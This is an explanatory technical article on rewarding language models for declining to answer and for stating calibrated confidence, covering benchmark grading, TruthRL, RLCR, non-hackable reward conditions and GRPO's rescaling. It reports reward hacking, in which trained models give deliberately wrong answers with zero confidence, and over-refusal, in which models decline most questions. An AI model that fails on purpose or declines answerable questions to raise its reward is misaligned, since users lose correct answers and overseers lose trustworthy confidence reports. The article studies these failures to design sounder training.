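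Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text mentions them many times.

Later training can teach a model to decline to answer instead of guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the preprint, says hallucinations are therefore not inevitable. It adds that greater accuracy will not eliminate them, because some questions have no available answer.

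Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to teach this because of how benchmarks grade answers. They examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade conversations on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some factual errors and a 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" may score below an invented answer even there.

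They use two OpenAI models to illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions as written, then also told the models that only correct answers earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
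| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When neither model is told how the test is graded, o4-mini answers a larger share of questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, although it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher. It scored lower before because it declined to answer some questions, not because it had less knowledge.

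The link from benchmarks to behaviour is less certain than the dominance proof. Right-or-wrong grading reinforces guessing directly when developers use it as a training reward. A benchmark can reinforce guessing only through developers' choices of data, algorithms and model versions, which depend partly on benchmark scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on SimpleQA, so the pressure to score well evidently doesn't decide every release.

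### Deriving the penalty

The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than declining. Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer earn −L. At belief p, answering has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

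For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better by declining. At exactly 75%, answering is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as declining. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, but the later version in *Nature* gives 3.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Value of a 60% guess | Value of an 80% guess | Value of a 95% guess |
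|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Answering also no longer dominates abstaining if wrong answers carry any penalty above zero. Answering scores higher than abstaining if the answer is right and lower if it is wrong, so the best choice depends on the probability the model assigns to its answer being right.

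An equivalent formula gives t points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, guessing is better than declining only if the guess has more than a 0.75 chance of being right. Exam boards have long used such schemes. India's JEE entrance exam penalizes wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

### TruthRL: training with three outcomes

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty of this kind in training. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model believes its answer has probability p of being correct, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for declining only when p is above 50%.

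They compared this with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. Declining to answer earns the same −1 as a wrong answer, so guessing still dominates declining. The binary reward is just the 1-or-0 formula on a different scale.

The researchers used GRPO to train two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. A language model judged the answers. The results below are for the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, when it also receives documents from a search.

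| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-outcome reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated declining to answer. The three-outcome reward halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. On a subset so hard that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with three outcomes declined 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the binary-reward model was wrong on nearly all of them.

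The difference arises because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose it samples two answers to a question, one declining to answer and one inventing a fact. Under the binary reward, both earn −1, so neither beats the average and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-outcome reward, declining earns 0 and inventing a fact earns −1, so training makes declining more likely and the invented answer less likely.

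If a group also contains a correct answer, the binary reward penalizes declining and inventing an answer equally. Declining always earns the lowest possible reward, so it can never score above the group's average, but an attempt sometimes does. Over many groups, the model learns to attempt every question. With the three-outcome reward, Wei and colleagues found that the share of refusals rose during training in groups with only wrong answers and refusals, but fell in groups with at least one correct answer.

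The paper's main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, is also the training reward, so it favors a model trained on that reward. The counts in the table are more informative. Averaged over CRAG and three benchmarks that the model hadn't trained on, the three-outcome version gave 28.9 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the binary version and 7.8 fewer right ones. So roughly one in five of the answers it withheld would have been right, well under the 50% above which answering raises the expected reward.

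The threshold transferred less well to MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning questions. The model answered 15.0% of questions correctly and 15.9% incorrectly, for a net score of −0.9. Declining every question would have scored 0, so the model was still answering too often.

### When models decline too much

Even with penalties, the formula doesn't favour declining everything if the model has some good answers, since declining always earns 0 and any answer above the threshold earns more on average. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, which moves the threshold, and the share of declined questions changed in the predicted direction.

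| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for declining works best, but this depends on their measure, which also gives no credit for declining. If the measure gave half a point each time a model declined, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, about 52 to 49.

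One of their runs did collapse when they replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model declined almost every question, answering 3.6% wrongly and, by the published figures, none correctly. Such a checker can reject a correct answer because of its wording, and the best choice under this reward depends on how likely the model believes the judge is to mark its answer right. If the checker recognizes only half of all correct answers, a model that is 90% sure of its answer has a 45% chance of earning the point, and declining becomes the better choice.

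A high penalty could also cause a collapse early in training. At a threshold of 90%, a model that is right half the time loses 4 points per answer on average, so it may learn to decline before it learns which of its answers are good. Once the model declines in every sampled response to a question, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from, and the model can get stuck declining. Starting with a low penalty and raising it might avoid this.

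The threshold also weakens the incentive for effort. With t = 0.75, a model earns 0 by declining whether its belief is 20% or 60%. Work that raises its belief from 20% to 60% therefore adds no reward, although a user might value the improvement.

Training without rewards can also make a model refuse too often. R-Tuning, which doesn't use reinforcement learning, trains a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it got wrong beforehand. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, a model trained this way on CRAG declined to answer 91.3% of a set of school-level math problems, while the one trained with the three-outcome reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

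### How often released models guess

Outsiders can measure guessing in released models without knowing how developers trained them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, developed for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The firm takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and defines the "hallucination rate" as the share on which the model guesses instead of declining.

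The rates varied widely in autumn 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model even though it often guessed. The rate can also change much faster than knowledge does. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly.

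These rates are not enough to infer the training reward. A model trained with a penalty of 3 will still guess often if it is overconfident and gives its wrong answers a 90% chance of being right. Another model might learn from written examples to decline, even if its reinforcement learning used right-or-wrong grading. Instructions also affect the rate. By the same measure, GPT-5-mini's rate on SimpleQA was 25% with the question alone and 98% when it was told to guess, though its training was the same.

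The test does give developers a reason to reduce guessing, because it counts towards the firm's overall ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the ranking score, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This discourages wild guesses, but the threshold for guessing depends on how much the model already knows. If a model gets half the questions right and declines the rest, one extra guess raises the combined score on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the model gets 30% right and declines the rest, the threshold is about 42%.

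### Choosing the threshold

No single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. They cite OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Its December 2025 version ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive penalty, whether 0.1 or 100, fits that ranking.

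They propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust, which they call an open rubric. A good model should then guess freely when there is no penalty for errors and answer only when nearly certain if the penalty is 9 points. One model can then be best under all the scoring rules, whereas with an unstated penalty a cautious model scores higher under some rules and a bold one under others.

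A test of the idea on SimpleQA used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared the answers, and declined if they disagreed. Without a stated penalty, this procedure lowered accuracy for all four models, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the scoring stated, it raised every model's score at every penalty. When the scoring gave no penalty for errors, the procedure chose the better of the two answers instead of declining.

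However, telling a model the penalty did not make it cautious enough. Without the precaution, all four models had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it does not show how well training with stated penalties would work.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a model also has to estimate the stakes. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and declined are crude categories that leave out useful hedges such as "I would guess 1947". A designer who doesn't want to pick one threshold can average the reward over many thresholds, which produces a reward for stated confidence.

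## Adding a confidence score to correctness: RLCR and its variants

A strictly proper reward for stated confidence can still give a model an incentive to answer incorrectly. Scoring rules were meant for weather forecasters and others who can't affect the outcome they predict. A language model chooses the answer it rates, so it can make the outcome perfectly predictable by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Whether this earns more reward than trying to answer correctly depends on how the formula weighs confidence against correctness.

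### The RLCR formula

Damani and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). Its formula is the answer-key reward minus the squared confidence error, so a right answer earns f(c) and a wrong one g(c):

f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)²

g(c) = −c²

The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a passage on what might be wrong with them, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1.

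The formula is proper, meaning the model earns the most on average by reporting its true confidence. An honest model that believes its answer has probability p of being right expects to earn p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer it thinks is most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

A reward can have the first property without the second. The confidence penalty alone (the Brier score) is zero whenever the model is certain of the outcome, even if it is certain that its answer is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right then earns −0.21 on average for an honest attempt and 0 for deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence. RLCR avoids this because the point it adds for a correct answer is just large enough to outweigh the penalty.

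### When deliberate errors pay

To see how narrow the margin is, multiply the confidence penalty by a weight k. An honest model pays (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages p(1 − p). Its expected reward is therefore

p − kp(1 − p)

A deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0 for any k.

With k = 1, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p², which is never negative. With k = 2, it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 on average, so the model gains 0.12 by failing on purpose. For any k above 1, an honest attempt earns more than a deliberate error only if p is above 1 − 1/k. This break-even point is 20% for k = 1.25 and 75% for k = 4.

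The logarithmic score has the same problem. If the formula adds it to the point for correctness with weight 1, honesty earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is negative until p reaches about 0.648.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier penalty with weight 2 | Logarithmic score with weight 1 | Deliberate error, zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0 |
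| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |

A smaller weight on the logarithmic score lowers the break-even point but never removes it, because the loss for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. Damani and colleagues show that a large enough reward for correctness removes the problem for any bounded proper rule, but no finite reward is guaranteed to do so for an unbounded one.

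In all these cases the stated confidence is honest, but the model has withheld its best answer. The formula doesn't distinguish between ways of withholding it, so "Unknown" and an invented name both earn 0 when given with zero confidence. A developer might be happy with "Unknown" on a hopeless question, but few would want it on a question the model has a 45% chance of getting right.

### A test for any confidence reward

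Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a confidence reward: interpretability, proper scoring and best effort. Interpretability requires the reward for a right answer to rise with stated confidence and the reward for a wrong one to fall. Best effort requires an honest model's expected reward to rise with its chance of being right. They call a formula that meets all three conditions non-hackable. A weak version allows rewards to stay level, so a reward based only on correctness meets it.

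Interpretability turns out to be redundant, since every proper rule has it, but it is easy to check by eye.

The main theorem reduces the conditions to a short calculation. A formula passes the weak version exactly when it passes the slope test for properness and, at the lowest confidence, rewards a right answer at least as much as a wrong one. The second requirement ensures best effort. A formula that passes the weak version also passes the strict version if the function w(c) from the slope test is positive everywhere.

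Checking the lowest confidence is enough because the slope of the honest reward at belief p equals the stake, f(p) − g(p), and under a proper rule the stake never shrinks as confidence rises. If the stake isn't negative at the lowest confidence, it isn't negative anywhere, so a better chance of being right never lowers the model's honest reward.

RLCR only just passes, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. With the Brier weight at 2, it fails because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. With the logarithmic score, it fails at any weight because a right answer at zero confidence earns minus infinity.

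A program that screens formulas on a grid needs only one more loop:

```
# Best effort: does a right answer ever earn less than a wrong one?
for c in grid:
    if f(c) < g(c):
        print c
```

This prints 1% to 24% for the doubled Brier penalty and 1% to 26% for the logarithmic score with weight 1. Deliberate errors increase the reward over a wider range, up to 50% for the doubled Brier penalty and 65% for the logarithmic score. With the doubled penalty, the honest reward is 0 at p = 0, falls until p reaches 25%, and returns to 0 at 50%. A model with p between 0 and 50% can therefore raise its reward to 0 by making sure it fails.

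The same gap affects a construction for developers who want a model to give up when its confidence is low. Tan and colleagues take a formula that passes and subtract its rewards at a chosen confidence τ, f(τ) for right answers and g(τ) for wrong ones. The best-effort condition then holds only above τ. With RLCR as the starting formula, an honest attempt with probability p of being right earns (p − τ)² on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns τ². The model therefore earns more by failing whenever p is below 2τ, so a developer who wants it to give up below 40% should set τ at 20%.

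### Averaging over abstention thresholds

The penalty scheme of Kalai and colleagues, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, leads to the same family of formulas. Suppose the model states a confidence c instead of deciding whether to answer. For every threshold t below c, the scorer treats the response as an attempt and applies the reward for that threshold. For every threshold above c, it treats the response as declined. If v(t) is the weight the designer puts on threshold t, adding up the rewards gives

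f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ v(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ v(t) t/(1 − t) dt

Tan and colleagues credit this construction to two 2026 papers by different teams, both with first authors named Wu. They prove that every such average passes the weak version of their test if the weights are continuous and nonnegative and the integrals are finite. Conversely, every formula that passes is such an average plus a fixed reward for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. Rewarding answers by the answer key alone is the case with zero weight on every threshold and fixed rewards of 1 and 0.

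Weighting all thresholds equally gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is the formula that passed the properness test earlier. Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) gives RLCR, so RLCR puts three quarters of its weight on thresholds below 50%. A developer who worries most about confident errors could put more weight on the high thresholds.

This view also shows why deliberate errors don't increase the reward. At each threshold, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 or less, so a right answer also earns more when averaged over the thresholds.

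Rewarding a model around a single confidence threshold teaches it much less about its confidence than RLCR does. Damani and colleagues trained one model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. This taught it only whether each answer was more or less than 50% likely to be right. When they then told it never to decline and asked for its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR on the same test.

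### What RLCR changed in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions, one from another third, and none from the rest. They used GRPO without one of its normalization steps.

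For comparison, they trained the same model on the answer key alone. They also trained a classifier, a second model of the same size, to read the first model's solutions and estimate the chance that each was right.

| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other test sets | ECE on six other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
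| Answer key alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Answer key, confidence from a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A low ECE alone doesn't show that confidence is informative, so the study also measured how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.50 after training on the answer key alone and 0.69 after RLCR, so RLCR's confidence is modestly informative.

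On unfamiliar tasks such as trivia, school mathematics and graduate-level science, the ECE was 0.21. That is half the untrained model's error, but confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 percentage points. RLCR models also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. On HotpotQA, the confidence in a question's competing answers added up to about 1, as it should, but on unfamiliar tasks the total was often higher.

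Averages over test sets can also make a bad method look good. The model trained on the answer key alone stated 85% to 100% confidence almost everywhere, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where all the methods got about 90% right.

In mathematics, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% without it. Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers because errors in checking answers could destabilize training. The restriction also affects what the confidence score means, because RLCR rewards a model for predicting whether the checker will accept its answer. Only if the checker is reliable is this the same as predicting whether the answer is right.

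Most of the improvement evidently came from the reward rather than from the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model trained on the answer key to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Skipping the analysis also shortened the average response from 249 tokens (pieces of words) to 113.

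RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. In separate experiments on a smaller Qwen model and a different set of mathematical problems, Tan and colleagues found that the ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.02 while accuracy stayed almost the same.

### Deliberate errors in training

Damani and colleagues first looked for deliberate errors in a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, so it was rarely sure. The instructions also allowed it to answer −1, which was never right, with zero confidence. Under RLCR, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. When the logarithmic score replaced the Brier penalty, the model answered −1 on nearly every question, and its accuracy fell to 0 even though its calibration was perfect.

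The logarithmic version did not collapse on HotpotQA. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and its ECE was 0.07. But the test questions always came with both relevant paragraphs, so deliberate errors on the hardest questions might have gone unnoticed.

Tan and colleagues looked at those questions separately. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, under each formula on four sets of questions. HotpotQA-Modified again left out two of the ten paragraphs supplied with each question. "Easy" questions kept both relevant paragraphs, "medium" ones kept one, and "hard" ones kept neither, so the model had to rely on memory. They also divided the math problems in BigMath and DeepMath-103K by difficulty. The table shows the share of correct answers after training.

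| Formula | Passes the test? | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key alone | Weakly | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | Yes | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Equal weight on all thresholds | Yes | 61.1% | 19.2% | 29.2% | 31.7% |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 2 | No | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic, weight 1 | No | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
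| Correctness plus logarithmic, weight 0.19 | Only above 0.5% confidence | 62.7% | 20.9% | 42.6% | 31.4% |
| Brier score alone | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the results closely match the arithmetic. The logarithmic formula, which has the higher break-even point, reduced accuracy more. Both formulas cut accuracy by a larger proportion on hard questions than on easy ones, as expected if the model gives up when it is unlikely to be right. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

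On DeepMath, both formulas destroyed accuracy at every level of difficulty, even on the easy problems, where the model trained on the answer key got 53% right. On BigMath, the same formulas did little harm. The doubled Brier penalty lowered accuracy on the hard problems by less than half a percentage point, although the model got only about a third of them right and would have earned a higher reward by failing many of them.

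Tan and colleagues leave open when deliberate errors appear, but average accuracy offers one clue. The two failing formulas caused small losses on BigMath and the original HotpotQA, where models trained on the answer key alone got about 67% and 66% right. The losses were large on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified, where models trained that way got roughly 45% and 42% right. The formulas' break-even points are 50% and 65%, so a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones would gain from a general habit of answering wrong on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified, but not on the other two sets.

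Some evidence suggests that the model could not tell them apart well. After training with the doubled Brier penalty, its confidence on the hard BigMath problems averaged about 46%, well above its accuracy of 32%. At a belief of 46%, failing on purpose gains only 0.04. But average accuracy can't be the full explanation, because the model got only 25% of BigMath right just before reinforcement learning began, so a habit of failing would have increased its reward then too. It may not have failed on purpose often enough for the algorithm to reinforce it, whereas the toy task's instructions listed −1 as an option.

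Results also depend heavily on the training set-up. Under the logarithmic formula, Tan and colleagues' model got only 20% of the easy questions right, while Damani and colleagues' larger model got almost 60% on a similar test. The models, learning rates and answer checkers all differed, so it is hard to say which difference explains the gap. Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B on some of the question sets and report that the results largely agreed with the theory.

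Passing the test did not always protect accuracy. The formula with equal weight on all thresholds passes the strict version, yet accuracy fell from 41.9% to 29.2% on hard DeepMath problems and from 53% to 33% on easy ones. The incentive to answer correctly may have been too weak. When a model believes it has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.30 under the answer key, 0.09 under RLCR and 0.05 under this formula, while deliberately failing earns 0 under all three. The best-effort condition requires the reward to rise with the chance of being right, but sets no minimum for how fast.

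### Why the small logarithmic weight was safe

The logarithmic formula with a weight of 0.19 fails the test in theory but did no visible harm to accuracy because the scale kept the model's confidence above zero. The model stated a whole number n from 0 to 100, which Tan and colleagues converted to (n + 0.5)/101, so the lowest possible confidence was 1/202, or about 0.5%.

They set the weight at 1/ln 202, so a right answer at the lowest confidence earns 1 + ln(1/202)/ln 202 = 0, and a wrong one earns slightly less, about −0.001. A right answer earns more than a wrong one at every confidence the model can state, which is all the best-effort condition requires. If the model could state a confidence arbitrarily close to zero, deliberate errors would earn more on average than trying to answer correctly whenever its chance of being right was below about 1.3%.

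By the same reasoning, the doubled Brier penalty would be safe on a confidence scale that started at 25%, because the stake is zero there and positive above. But the model could not then report that an answer was only 5% likely to be right.

The small weight reduces the penalty for false confidence along with the incentive to fail. On the hard BigMath problems, the model trained with it stated an average confidence of about 62% but got 31% right. With a weight of 1, average confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, though accuracy was lower.

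### Training the confidence but not the answer

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to keep the confidence reward from affecting the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, using the logarithmic score with no reward for correctness. Judged by its formula alone, this reward is among the worst. When Tan and colleagues used it to train a model's whole output, accuracy fell to about zero on every set of questions.

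*Rewarding Doubt* avoids the collapse by generating the answer first and treating it as fixed. The model then states a confidence from 0 to 10. The training algorithm reinforces only the choice of that number, so it never reinforces a deliberate error in the answer, even when a reward follows.

With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. In four other models, accuracy on TriviaQA changed by less than two percentage points, although the updates change parameters that the model also uses to write answers and so could have affected accuracy.

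Transfer to other subjects was uneven. The ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but stayed close to 0.29 on CommonsenseQA, although the confidence scores there became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues tested the effect of this separation using the Brier score and a model already trained on the answer key. When the reward applied to the whole output, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and accuracy fell to 0. When it applied only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08. Whether a formula passes the check therefore depends on which parts of the output it trains. If the answer is fixed, properness is enough and the best-effort condition is unnecessary.

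But this training can't improve the answers. In the same comparison, the confidence was also worse than RLCR's at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.53 against 0.69. Damani and colleagues suggest that learning the answer and the confidence together may help with both, or that a model already trained on the answer key is a poor starting point.

ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, also leaves the answer alone, but it doesn't use reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, ConfTuner reads off the probability qᵢ that the model would state each confidence i from 0 to 100. It then calculates the average Brier penalty over all these possible statements:

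penalty = Σ qᵢ (a − i/100)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model would say "90" with probability 0.7 and "20" with probability 0.3. The average penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04 ≈ 0.58. Ordinary fine-tuning then shifts probability towards lower numbers.

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence score only after the model writes it. ConfTuner compares all 101 possible scores on every question, so it can teach a model to say "20" even if the model has only ever said "90".

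The benefit differed widely between models. When Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, ECE on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model. A proper rule guarantees that a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its honest confidence, but it doesn't guarantee that training will teach the model to do so.

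### Clipping and coarse scales

The guarantees so far assume that the model can state any probability and that the formula scores it exactly. Real systems often cap extreme confidence values and restrict the model to a short list of numbers.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues raise any confidence below 0.001 to 0.001 and lower any above 0.999 to 0.999. Within these limits the score remains strictly proper. Beyond either limit, every confidence earns the same score as the limit itself, so a model has no reason to distinguish 99.95% from 100%. The paper's text describes the limits correctly, but its printed formula puts the limit for wrong answers at the wrong end, so full confidence in a wrong answer would still earn minus infinity.

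On a coarse scale, the model has to round its confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that for any formula that is proper on the full scale, the permitted value just below or just above the model's belief is a best choice. For example, a model that is 83% sure and can state only multiples of 10% should say 80% or 90%.

Reporting the allowed value nearest the model's actual confidence always earns the highest expected reward under the Brier score, but not under the logarithmic score. In *Rewarding Doubt*, a 10 earns more on average than a 9 only when the model is more than about 97.8% sure, because the penalty for a wrong answer is about 6.9 at a confidence of 10 and 2.3 at 9. A model that is 96% sure should therefore say 9, though 10 is nearer. Someone who reads "9 out of 10" as 90% will underestimate the model's confidence in these cases.

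A score can stand for a different percentage than a reader expects. Li and colleagues also use a scale from 0 to 9 with evenly spaced values, so 9 stands for 100% and 5 for about 56%. Tan and colleagues' conversion moves the ends slightly, to 0.5% and 99.5%. The reward encourages honest reporting in terms of these converted values, so anyone who displays the confidence to users has to apply the same conversion.

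## A sound formula distorted by the training algorithm: GRPO

A strictly proper formula makes honest confidence the best choice only if training uses the rewards unchanged. GRPO rescales them first, which can end up rewarding exaggerated confidence instead when outcomes are uncertain. A formula can therefore pass every test of the formula itself and still train an overconfident model.

### From rewards to updates

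GRPO rescales the rewards for a group of G answers in two steps. It subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their average. Researchers call the result the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. GRPO then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. If three of four answers earn 1 and the fourth earns 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one has −1.73.

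With right-or-wrong rewards, the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, without changing which answers in a group are better. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), an earlier variant called Dr. GRPO dropped the division because of this bias, and also dropped a second division by answer length.

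The effect on accuracy can be small. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters solved 52.6% of school math problems after 80 steps of standard GRPO, compared with 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without either division. A developer who has trained only on math might see no reason to remove the divisions.

### Why the subtraction is harmless and the division is not

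When a model forecasts an uncertain event, the formula scores every answer in the group against the same outcome. Subtracting the average shifts all the rewards equally, so the gaps between them don't change. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that, for a group of G answers, the subtraction multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction unchanged. The update shrinks slightly because the group average includes each answer's own reward.

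GRPO divides by a different number for each outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The table shows how GRPO treats both under the Brier score.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, reward | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 90%, reward | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 70%, after subtraction | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
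| 90%, after subtraction | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| 70%, after division | −1 | +1 | −0.40 |
| 90%, after division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The Brier score penalizes the 90% forecast heavily when the event doesn't happen, and this penalty outweighs the forecast's small gains when it does. The standard deviation is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, so dividing by it shrinks the penalty four times as much as the gains. The exaggerated forecast then gets a higher reward on average because it is closer to the outcome 70% of the time.

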